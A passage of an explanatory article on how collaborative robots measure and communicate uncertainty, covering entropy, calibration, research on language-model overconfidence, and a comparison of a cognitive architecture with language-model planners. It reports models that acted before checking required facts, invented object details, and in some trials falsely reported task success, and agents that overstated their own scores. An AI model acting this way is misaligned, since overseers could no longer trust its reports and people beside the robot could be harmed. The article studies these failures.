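# How robots recognise and communicate uncertainty instead of acting on confident misinterpretations

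## What a robot can be uncertain about, and how doubt is measured

A collaborative robot works beside a person on a shared task such as assembling a machine or tidying a kitchen. Many such robots now take instructions in ordinary language. Before it moves, the robot has to interpret the instruction, the objects and the situation, and its interpretation can be wrong. The person can often correct the mistake in a word or two, but only if the robot's behaviour shows that it is unsure. Research on the problem therefore covers both how a robot can detect that it may be wrong and how it can tell the person in time.

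Suppose a person tells a robot, "hand me the wrench", and there are two wrenches on the workbench. The robot sees both clearly and can grip either, but it does not know which one the speaker means. This is referential uncertainty, or uncertainty about which object a description refers to. The speaker can resolve it by saying "the small one".

A robot can understand an instruction clearly and still be uncertain about what is in front of it. If a rag covers half of a single wrench on a bench, the visible handle might belong to a pair of pliers. Asking its partner might help, but so would lifting the rag. In *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar case, in which a robot is sent to fetch a toy car from under a table but can't see the car. They advise the robot to move and look.

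A robot has a knowledge gap when its plan needs a fact it does not have, such as which of two closed drawers holds the wrench. It has competence uncertainty when it understands a task but is unsure whether it can complete it. For example, the wrench may be in plain view but flat against a steel plate, where the gripper tends to slip. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes real cases of limited competence. In one task, the robot could fetch a package, scissors and a bowl, but a human had to cut the package open. In another, assembling a toy car, the robot could not do four of the eight steps and had a low success rate on one other.

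These doubts call for different remedies, so a single number for how unsure the robot is leaves out information the partner needs. Asking "which wrench?" doesn't help if the gripper slips. Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for robot arms in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, where an arm may be physically able to do the job and still be unsure what it is looking at.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and chance

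Researchers often conflate two ways an instruction can be unclear. An expression is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct interpretations, as "the wrench" does when there are two wrenches. It is vague when its boundary is not sharp. Sun and colleagues give the example "clean this table thoroughly", where there is only one table but no definite point at which it becomes thoroughly clean. "Move closer to the table" is both ambiguous and vague in a room with several tables. A robot can resolve ambiguity by asking which interpretation the person means. With vagueness, there may be no list of options to offer, so the robot has to propose a standard ("shall I stop when the crumbs are gone?") or start and let the person judge.

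A second distinction concerns where uncertainty comes from. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the robot does not know, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or noise. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, illustrates epistemic uncertainty with an image classifier trained on pictures of a hundred dogs and one cat. It does badly on cats, but more pictures of cats would fix this. The notes illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with the example of measuring a table with a ruler. The readings differ slightly each time, and further readings are just as noisy.

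The robot can find out which of the two wrenches this speaker wants today by asking, though it could not learn this from any amount of training data. The usual shorthand, that epistemic uncertainty is reducible and aleatoric uncertainty is not, works badly here because the doubt looks irreducible only from the standpoint of training. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that once a chatbot can ask follow-up questions, whether its uncertainty counts as reducible depends on whether it still intends to ask. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) concludes more generally that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proposes dividing epistemic uncertainty into the part that more data of the same kind can remove and the part that only data from a different source can remove. For example, a thousand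 more frames from the same camera would show the same view of the rag on the bench, while one frame from the side might resolve the doubt.

There is also a practical objection to the split. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which the two estimates, computed separately for the same inputs, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, meaning that they ranked the inputs in nearly the same order despite being meant to measure different things. They still think the terms are useful for explaining a method's purpose, provided that the user defines them. For a working robot, it seems more useful to ask what would remove the doubt: a second look, a question, physical help from a person, or nothing available at the time.

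### The models that do the interpreting

Many current robots use foundation models to interpret instructions and images. These are large models that developers train on broad data and reuse for many purposes. A language model learns from text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and it writes by choosing one token at a time. In a robot, it often acts as the planner, turning an instruction such as "tidy the bench" into a list of steps. A vision-language model takes both images and text, so it can answer a question about a photograph or pick out the object that fits a description.

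A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Zollo and Zemel (2025) write in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* that developers usually build a VLA from a vision-language model, which was itself built from a language model. Some VLAs still output tokens, as language models do. OpenVLA expresses each command to the arm as seven tokens, one for each dimension of the movement.

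A model that works with tokens computes a probability for every token it might produce next, so a possible measure of doubt is already available. In a VLA, however, this probability refers to the next small movement. Zollo and Zemel point out that training does not tie it directly to whether the whole task will succeed, and they treat the link as something to test.

An older way to detect a lack of knowledge is to train several copies of a model (typically five, according to Valdenegro-Toro) and see where their predictions differ. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) considers such ensembles computationally infeasible at the scale of foundation models. It favours methods that need less computation and can be added to a trained model, such as conformal prediction, which uses past cases with known answers to list the interpretations that a robot cannot rule out.

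### Belief and entropy

Measuring doubt first requires a list of the alternatives and a probability for each. This list is called a belief distribution, and its probabilities sum to one. If the speaker is equally likely to mean either of two wrenches, the robot assigns 0.5 to each. If the speaker has just been tightening a small bolt, the robot might assign 0.97 to the small wrench and 0.03 to the large one.

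Entropy condenses the list into one number:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy of a belief, measured in nats, is the sum of each alternative's probability times the natural logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. A belief of 0.5/0.5 gives 0.69 nats, the maximum for two alternatives, while 0.97/0.03 gives about 0.13 and complete certainty gives zero. A simpler measure is one minus the largest probability, but it does not reflect how the remaining probability is spread. It gives 0.5 for both 0.5/0.5 and 0.5/0.25/0.25, although their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04 nats.

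An experiment by Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, gives a feel for the scale. A human Helper who could see a target pattern told an AI Worker, a vision-language model, which of 24 puzzle pieces to place. In a separate call, the researchers asked the model for its belief over all 24 pieces. They then replayed recorded turns with rewritten instructions, from over-specified ones that gave the piece's number, colour and pattern down to "Place the next piece." Across that range the entropy of the belief rose from 1.29 to 2.77 nats, and the error rate went from 0% to 77%. (The researchers call the bare instructions vague. In Sun and colleagues' terms they are ambiguous, since each fits many distinct pieces.)

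An even spread over all 24 pieces would give an entropy of 3.18 nats. An entropy of 2.77 corresponds to an even spread over about 16 pieces, and 1.29 to one over three or four, which is a lot of reported doubt for instructions that the model never got wrong. The reported entropy therefore moved in the right direction, but its absolute level was hard to trust. Entropy also doesn't measure correctness. A robot that assigns a probability of 0.97 to the wrong wrench has the same low entropy as one that assigns 0.97 to the right wrench. Detecting such a confident error requires comparing the robot's belief with what turned out to be true.

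### Calibration and discrimination

A robot is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that when it reports 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. The definition of "right" differs between studies. Poelitz and colleagues count a placement as right when the Worker chose the piece that the Helper meant, whereas Zollo and Zemel count a trial as right when the robot finished the task. A robot could be well calibrated about which wrench the speaker wants but badly overconfident about its ability to hand it over.

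The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the cases into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to the number of cases:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

The Brier score does not use bins. It is the average of (c − z)², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect score is zero on both measures.

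Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well the confidence score distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. It is commonly measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often that bet wins, counting a tie as half a win. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

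Three imaginary robots show how the measures come apart. Each handles 100 requests and picks the right tool 60 times.

| What the robot reports | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 50 requests (45 right), 30% on the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 99% on the first 50, 90% on the other 50, with the same results | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.81 |

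The robot that always reports 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help its partner choose which of the 100 tools to check. *Beyond ECE* (2026) proves more generally that a flat confidence profile can have an ECE of zero and carry no information about which answers are wrong. With the second robot, checking only the low-confidence requests catches 35 of the 40 errors and involves 15 needless checks. The third robot ranks its answers just as well, but a partner who takes "90%" literally will accept 35 wrong tools out of 50.

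Researchers disagree about which property deserves priority. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) rates AUROC as less interpretable and less useful in deployment, because a model can inflate all its confidences by the same amount and keep its score. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, prefers AUROC, and his results support this. He asked a small vision-language model to identify food in photographs he had degraded, and its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. On moderately darkened images, calibration error was low because the pictures were easy enough for the model to get 92 of 100 right. Yet the stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.61 on those images, against 0.92 for the probabilities the model had assigned to its own answer tokens. When he darkened the images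 severely, accuracy fell to 22%, but stated confidence was still 0.87, and the ECE rose to 0.65.

How accurate a robot's confidence score needs to be probably depends on how it is used. If the robot asks for help whenever the score falls below a cutoff, the score mainly needs to rank likely correct interpretations above likely mistakes, and someone can set the cutoff from past cases. If a person reads the score, or the robot uses it to weigh the burden of asking a question against the harm of a mistake, the score has to match how often the robot is actually correct.

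Calibration is also the easier of the two to repair. In the recorded puzzle games that Poelitz and colleagues analysed, GPT-4.1's raw token probabilities averaged 0.97, but it placed the right piece only 53% of the time, for an ECE of 0.44. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a constant fitted on separate cases, reduced the ECE to 0.16. AUROC went from 0.64 to 0.62, so the model was no better at telling its good placements from its bad ones. Asking the model separately for its belief gave an ECE of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.65, but the difference in AUROC was not statistically significant.

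An AUROC of 0.65 is below the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports for language models on factual questions. In the paper's simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant discarding 52% of the correct ones. At 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. A robot with a similar AUROC would often interrupt its partner to ask about a tool it was about to choose correctly.

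### From the robot's doubt to the human's decision

Even an accurate confidence score has no effect unless the robot communicates it. Poelitz and colleagues describe four capabilities needed to resolve a robot's uncertainty. The robot must identify its uncertainty and communicate it, and the human must recognise it and act on it. At the workbench, the robot registers two candidate wrenches and asks, "the large one or the small one?" The person recognises this as a real question about the tool and answers it. All four steps must succeed, so modest weaknesses compound. If each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole process would work about 41% of the time.

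Each link can fail separately. Identification fails when the robot settles on one wrench and gives almost no weight to the possibility of the other. It can also fail when the robot picks up doubts that don't matter to the task, which is why *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* lists task relevance among the open problems. If there is only one wrench, a robot unsure whether its handle is red or orange doesn't need to mention it.

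Communication often failed in the puzzle task. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of image-based instruction turns, and GPT-5, which asked most often of the three models compared, did so on 16.7%. More often, the Worker placed a piece and repeated the Helper's brief description. A silent robot arm can also fail to communicate doubt. Bector and colleagues observe that a robot may appear more certain than its perception warrants if it carries out every action with an identical motion profile.

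Without signals of uncertainty, people have little to help them recognise mistakes. When Poelitz and colleagues showed participants the Worker's original messages but hid its board, the participants accepted 78% of the wrong placements and 79% of the right ones.

Asking a person to resolve a robot's doubt helps only if the person has something to contribute. Kirchhof and colleagues note that users can usually say what they intend, but may not know a missing fact any better than the robot does. For example, a user can say at once that they want the small wrench, but if they have forgotten which drawer it is in, the robot would do better to open a drawer than to keep asking.

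## Why foundation models give wrong answers with confidence

A language model can assign two wrenches almost equal probabilities and still write a sentence that mentions only one of them. It can also assign nearly all the probability to the wrong wrench. The person at the workbench can't tell these cases apart, because either way the robot picks up a wrench and reports that it has done so. In the first case the robot needs a way to express the uncertainty in its probabilities, but in the second those probabilities show almost none, so it needs some other check on its interpretation.

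### From token probabilities to a committed answer

Suppose a robot's planning model responds to "hand me the wrench" with the command "PICK wrench 2". The model writes the command one token at a time, and after "PICK wrench" it might give "2" a probability of 0.55 and "1" a probability of 0.45. Many systems choose the most probable token, "2", and send only the finished text to the arm's controller, so the controller never receives the probabilities. Choosing the token at random according to the probabilities would sometimes produce "1" instead, but the command still wouldn't show how uncertain the choice was.

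The text that follows makes it even harder to see that the choice was close. The probability of each word depends on what the model has already written, so once it has written "wrench 2", it is very likely to produce a report such as "I have picked up the small wrench". That report reads just as smoothly whether the model gave "wrench 2" a probability of 55% or 99%.

Engineers can sometimes read the probabilities before the software discards them, but the numbers describe wording. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities:

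p(answer | prompt) = Π p(tokenₜ | prompt, earlier tokens)

If a model's confidence in an answer is the product of its token probabilities, a ten-token answer at 0.95 per token scores about 0.60, while a two-token answer with the same meaning scores 0.90. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that even on multiple-choice questions, the measured confidence depends on which tokens researchers count as the answer and how they allow for its length. A more serious problem for a robot is that token probabilities depend on the interpretation the model has already made. If it has taken "the wrench" to mean the small one, the probability of the token for the small wrench should be near 1, even if that interpretation was little better than a coin toss.

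In a puzzle game where a human Helper instructs an AI Worker, GPT-4.1 had an average confidence of 0.97 but chose the right piece in only 53% of 554 placements. It wrote its moves in the form "PLACE piece #13 at (1,2)". To measure confidence, Poelitz and colleagues took the 20 most probable tokens at the position of the piece number, added up the probabilities of those that named the same piece, and rescaled the totals to sum to one. They then checked each move against their own annotation of the piece the Helper had meant.

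In these games, most of the uncertainty was already missing from the model's scores before the software chose a token. Temperature scaling had to divide the scores by 16.5 to bring the average confidence down to the actual accuracy. Dividing by that much turns odds of 1,000 to 1 into about 1.5 to 1.

### Asking for the belief separately

Poelitz and colleagues also measured GPT-4.1's confidence in the same moves a second way. In a separate call that did not affect the placement, they gave the model the same conversation, board and pieces, but asked for a probability for each of the 24 pieces instead of a move. These probabilities were much better calibrated. The placed piece received an average of 0.55, so the model's stated probabilities could show substantial doubt about a move even when its action tokens implied near certainty.

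Asking the Worker for its belief separately mostly corrected its average level of confidence. The Brier score improved from 0.44 to 0.25, but a Worker that reported 53% for every placement would also have scored 0.25. With an AUROC of 0.65, the elicited belief was hardly better than the action tokens at identifying wrong moves. A robot could use such a belief to warn its partner that it is wrong about half the time, but it would struggle to identify which moves are wrong.

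In the puzzle game, confidence may have been lower in the separate belief call partly because that call did not include a placement of the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six models a question with a candidate answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The same answer, word for word, appeared sometimes as the model's own earlier reply and sometimes as a suggestion from the user. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked. The puzzle experiment did not test this explanation.

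Token probabilities are sometimes a better guide than stated confidence. In Ferdous's tests on degraded food photographs, they separated right from wrong answers much better. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared the two on multiple-choice knowledge questions. In African languages, the calibration error was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probabilities, while in English the two were about equal. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that earlier comparisons disagree, and that which of the two looks better can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same.

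The elicited belief in the puzzle game also differs from a single confidence rating, because the model must give every rival piece a probability. Results for one form of question may not carry over to the other. A team building a robot would have to compare elicited beliefs with token probabilities on its own task, if it has access to both. Poelitz and colleagues had only the elicited belief for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which did not provide token probabilities in their set-up.

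### Vague instructions and look-alike objects

Poelitz and colleagues tested what makes the elicited belief rise and fall by replaying recorded turns to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, changing one thing at a time. Each replay was a single prompt containing the conversation so far, so the experiment tests only individual decisions and does not show how a question would have changed the rest of the game.

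Each step from a full description towards "Place the next piece" added about 0.3 nats of entropy for GPT-4.1 and about 0.5 for the newer models. Each step also reduced the share of turns on which the newer models placed a piece by 22 to 25 percentage points, compared with 9 or 10 for GPT-4.1.

Changing the pieces while keeping the instruction fixed, for example "place the spiral piece", had a very different effect. On one board, the target was the only piece of its shape family. On another, there were five look-alikes from the same family, and errors rose from 19% to 50%. If a model is certain when one piece fits, its entropy should rise by 1.79 nats when six fit equally well. The comparison had two steps, from the board with no look-alikes to the original board, and from there to the board with five. The models' reported entropy rose by only 0.05 to 0.19 nats per step, or at most about 0.4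 in total. They also kept placing pieces about as often as before, apart from a small drop for GPT-5.5 when it received the pieces as text.

The entropy hardly changed because the model shifted its belief to one wrong piece instead of spreading it over the look-alikes. When the researchers compared the same turn on the distinctive and confusing boards, the most probable piece had changed on 38% of image turns. Of those changes, 79% were to a look-alike, against about 15% expected by chance. The top probability fell by 0.07 when the most probable piece changed and by 0.06 when it stayed the same, so switching pieces barely lowered the model's confidence any further. A robot that asks whenever entropy is high would miss such a shift.

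A plausible explanation for the difference is that vagueness can be detected from the wording alone. "Place the next piece" lacks a description, whereas "place the spiral piece" seems specific until someone compares it with everything on the board. Poor vision may contribute, because replacing the images with written descriptions raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original turns from 53% to 66% and GPT-5's from 58% to 72%. But it can't be the whole explanation, because with written descriptions, look-alikes increased errors even more steeply, and entropy still rose much less than it did with vague instructions.

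A Worker that chose a piece without asking was bound to make some of these errors. If six pieces fit the description, even a Worker that read the board perfectly would have to guess. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) tests five vision-language models on this problem. When several objects fit, a model should list them or ask, and the "over-answer rate" measures how often it commits to one instead. The paper's subtitle places the fault in acting on evidence that the models do perceive. In the puzzle game, the fault seems to start earlier, since the reported belief gave little sign that several pieces fit. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) describes a similar problem in questions about images, where the entropy over a model's answers can fail to reflect ambiguity in the evidence.

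On this evidence, a robot is more likely to register doubt when told to "pass me the next thing" than when told to "pass me the small wrench" at a bench with three small wrenches. The second instruction is more dangerous because the person giving it probably thinks it is clear.

### Why training rewards a guess

Models make confident errors partly because of how developers train and grade them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. A model can learn grammar and spelling from patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way and has to have seen it. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a model calibrated to its training text will get such facts wrong at least about as often as the share of them that appears only once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once,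 the model should invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

This argument concerns facts that a model could have memorised. It applies when a robot needs a torque setting printed in one obscure manual, but not when it needs to know which of two wrenches the speaker wants today, because no training text contains the answer.

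Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks reward guessing. They award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer, an admission of ignorance or a request for clarification. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores better however small p is. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. A robotics benchmark that counted only correct deliveries on the first attempt, with no credit for questions, would create the same incentive to guess.

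OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered nearly every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first.

If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of three points, the cutoff is 75%. The planner that gave one wrench 0.55 and the other 0.45 would lose 0.8 points on average by guessing, so it would do better to abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adapt to it.

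*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the work, tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one part of the experiment, the model answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this safeguard cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% of questions, but right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. Ordinary accuracy scoring would therefore rate GPT-5 lower with the safeguard than without it. The result shows that such scoring can favour guessing over abstaining, though it doesn't prove that leaderboards caused the models to guess.

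Telling the models the scoring rules was not enough either. All four abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but without the safeguard, every one scored below zero at penalties of three or nine points, which is worse than if it had answered nothing.

Training experiments give more direct evidence about incentives. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained small models with several rewards and found the most overconfidence when the reward depended on correctness alone. Rewards based on the Brier score produced well-calibrated models. The mathematics explains why. If a model is right with probability p and states confidence c, its expected Brier penalty is

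p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

which is smallest when c = p. Under a correctness-only reward the stated confidence has no effect on the score, so nothing in the reward corrects an inflated number.

### Preference training since GPT-4

After pretraining, developers usually train a model to follow instructions and then to produce the answers that people prefer. In 2023 OpenAI published plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less well calibrated afterwards. Many researchers have since treated preference training as the standard explanation for overconfidence.

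The pattern still appears in some open models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and fully trained versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The further training raised average accuracy by about five percentage points, but it also raised average calibration error from 0.06 to 0.22. The error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 in the small Gemma 3 4B. Most of the increase remained when the researchers removed the chat format, so the format was only a minor cause. Because the comparison treats everything after pretraining as one package, it cannot show how much of the increase came from preference training.

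*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that optimising Qwen3-4B for reward made it overconfident, and that further training on example answers restored its calibration.

The 2023 finding no longer works as a general rule, because recent commercial models have all had extensive training of this kind, yet their calibration varies widely. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked models to attach a probability to each multiple-choice answer. Claude Opus 4.6 was close to perfectly calibrated, with a smoothed calibration error of 0.059. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model but had a calibration error of 0.115, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stated confidence had almost no relationship to its accuracy.

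*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a similar split between newer models that answered questions from evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was correct about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried. Even so, across models from six labs, 120 of 167 wrong answers to the buried-evidence questions had a stated confidence above 80%. No model declined to answer, but the test gave no credit for declining.

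Models can underestimate their own performance as well as overestimate it. In *AgentTime* (2026), coding agents estimated their scores on programming tasks they had just finished. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%, whereas Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. Robots built on different models may therefore need corrections in opposite directions.

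Developers rarely publish figures showing how well a given model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reviewed the technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Do the models know when they are wrong?

Language models can sometimes detect when they are wrong, although critics often say they can't. The strongest evidence comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). In this study, GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and got 64% right. Its token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90, far above the 0.65 in the puzzle game. When the researchers repeated the questions with a fifth option,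 to decline, GPT-4o declined 57% of them. Its confidence in the first round predicted which ones it declined much better than question difficulty did.

Researchers tested whether confidence affected how often a model declined to answer, using Gemma 3 27B because they could alter its internal activity. They found a direction in that activity that separated high-confidence from low-confidence answers, and pushed the model along it. The model declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Most of this change occurred because the push shifted the model's confidence in the answer options, which supports the view that models contain a usable signal of their uncertainty.

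However, GPT-4o's decisions to decline questions only loosely followed its confidence. It declined more than half the questions, but this raised its accuracy only from 64% on all questions to 69% on those it answered. If it had answered only the 43% of questions on which it was most confident, its AUROC of 0.90 implies an accuracy of about 94%, assuming that the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Other models rarely declined, with Llama 3.1 70B declining 4% of the questions. An instruction to decline below a stated confidence worked for GPT-4o but had little effect on Gemma until the researchers reworded it.

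*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason why a model's stated confidence can differ from its internal estimate of being right. It found that the models' internal activity holds well-calibrated information about accuracy along one direction and stated confidence along another, almost at a right angle to the first. The confidence a model states can therefore change while its internal estimate stays nearly the same. The problem here is how the model expresses doubt, which better training or a tool that reads the internal signal could help correct.

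The models also expressed uncertainty poorly in the puzzle game. GPT-5.5, the newest of the three, asked for clarification on only 6.2% of image turns, less than half as often as GPT-5. The models could ask good questions, since most of those they asked named the piece causing the confusion. *CLARA* (2026), which adds clarification questions to vision-language models, reports that without specific guidance such models overestimate their ability to connect vague commands to what they see.

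Making the Worker express doubt whenever its reported uncertainty was high would have told its partner little about which moves to check. Poelitz and colleagues tested a rule that adds an expression of doubt whenever the entropy of the belief is above its median. Depending on the model and on whether it saw images or text, the rule would have flagged 57% to 68% of the wrong placements, but also 41% to 48% of the right ones.

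The gap between 0.90 on factual questions and 0.65 in the puzzle game probably reflects the kind of knowledge involved. A fact may have appeared many times in a model's training data, and some of the wrong options in the factual test were unrelated to the question. In the puzzle game, the piece a person means depends on that person and on the objects currently on the board. A good score on a factual test is therefore weak evidence that a robot will notice when it has chosen the wrong object.

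The critics' claim is wrong for GPT-4o on factual questions, where the model had a good signal but used it poorly. The claim is much closer to the truth for look-alike objects, where the reported belief contained little doubt to express. Poelitz and colleagues suggest using other measures besides entropy, including the margin between the leading candidates and how easily the objects are confused. At the workbench, a robot could count how many wrenches fit "the small wrench" and, if more than one does, ask which is meant, even when its model's confidence is 97%.

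## Checking for missing knowledge before acting

A robot can find gaps in its knowledge by comparing a list of what its plan requires with a record of what it knows, without relying on its language model's confidence. Suppose a plan to fetch a part requires the part's location and appearance, but the robot has recorded only the location. It can then ask what the part looks like before it moves.

Cognitive architectures take this approach. They reason over explicitly stored knowledge, such as concepts and procedures, which their builders can read and correct. In *HARMONIC*, Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2025) credit robots of this kind with "recognizing and communicating uncertainty instead of confidently producing incorrect interpretations". Their evidence at that point was two demonstrations of their own robot system, also called HARMONIC. A year later they compared the system directly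 with language models.

### How OntoAgent finds the gap

HARMONIC has two layers. The upper layer uses a cognitive architecture called OntoAgent to interpret language, choose plans and talk to people. The lower layer moves the robot and avoids collisions, and it keeps running while OntoAgent deliberates.

OntoAgent draws on four stores of knowledge. Its ontology defines kinds of objects and events and the relations between them, including what can make an engine overheat. Its scripts describe procedures and their preconditions, which must hold before a procedure can run. Its episodic memory records past events, and its situation model holds what OntoAgent currently treats as true about the task.

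*Why Cognitive Robotics Matters* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes a ship-maintenance scenario in which a mechanic named Daniel tells a robot, "The engine is overheating." The robot's OntoAgent system turns the sentence into linked concepts, which record that a person is describing a mechanical problem, that the problem is overheating, and that it affects the engine in the room. There is only one engine, so it is clear which one Daniel means. The ontology links overheating to two possible causes, a blocked pipe and a faulty thermostat. The robot reports both and gives each a weight of 0.5, because it has no evidence yet favouring either. Daniel and the robot then learn from a search of the service log that the thermostat is too old.

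Daniel then says, "Go fetch a new thermostat." OntoAgent represents this as a request from Daniel for the robot to fetch a thermostat, and represents "new" as a numerical range for the thermostat's age. It then creates a fetch plan from the matching script and compares the plan's requirements with its situation model. The search step needs a location and a description of the thermostat. Episodic memory supplies the location, but the description is missing.

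The missing description triggers a metascript, a procedure for dealing with problems in other plans. This one is for requesting information from a teammate, so the robot asks, "What does the thermostat look like?" Daniel describes it, and the robot acknowledges the answer before setting off for the storeroom.

This check depends on whether an entry is present, not on a confidence score, and the robot asks for whatever is missing. *HARMONIC* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2024) shows the same mechanism with a longer list in a second task, where a ground robot and a drone look for lost keys. The paper prints part of their script, which pairs each precondition with its own request, including requests for the object's type, its features and where somebody last saw it. The robot already knew that it was looking for keys, so it asked only about their features and last known place. The answer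 moved the entryway up the search order.

In the ship scenario, the robot identified objects by the markers on them. The demonstration therefore shows how OntoAgent handles gaps in its stored knowledge, but not how it would handle a thermostat it could not recognise.

### Six language models in the same robot

HARMONIC's upper layer is replaceable, so Oruganti and colleagues could swap OntoAgent for a language model. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have newer successors.

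Each model had the same movement commands as OntoAgent and access to the service log, and twice a second it received a new report of what the robot perceived. Each model ran five trials relying on its own knowledge and five with a tool that retrieved OntoAgent's procedures in plain English, for a total of 60 trials across all models. The fetch procedure required the robot to know the object's identifying features and storage location before taking any physical action. A trial counted as premature if the model sent a physical command before verifying both.

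| Measure | OntoAgent | Models on their own knowledge | Models with the procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted prematurely | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Invented features of an object | 0% | 100% | 57% |
| Suggested causes before reading the log | 100% | 7% | 70% |
| Invented facts per trial | 0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Chose the right search command | 100% | 57% | 93% |
| Completed the task | 100% | 47% | 83% |

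The procedures helped on most measures, but unevenly. Only three of the six models became less likely to act prematurely. Haiku 4.5, one of the smaller models, improved most, while Gemini 3 Pro did not improve even though it retrieved the procedures. Opus 4.6 retrieved the fetch procedure in 80% of its trials but never followed it.

The share of trials in which the models expressed uncertainty about the diagnosis also rose, from 43% to 93%, but the number of invented facts did not fall. (The small rise in the table is not statistically significant.) Oruganti and colleagues conclude that the models were imitating calibration. That may be right, but the measure records only whether a diagnosis contained a hedge, not whether the hedged claim was false. Some of the added caution was probably appropriate, since the overheating had two plausible causes.

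One early decision, such as the choice of search command, can ruin a task. One command made the robot scan as it drove and stop by itself when it detected the target. The other sent it to a stored location and relied on the model to order a stop, but by the time the model had processed an image, the robot had driven past the target. All 15 trials with the wrong command failed without recovery. Seven ended in repetitive loops, three in a standstill and one with the robot losing track of where it had been. In the other four, the model reported success without having found the thermostat.

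### The argument for symbolic authority

Oruganti and colleagues draw a broad conclusion from these results. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A robot that works near people must confirm that it has the facts its plan needs before it acts.
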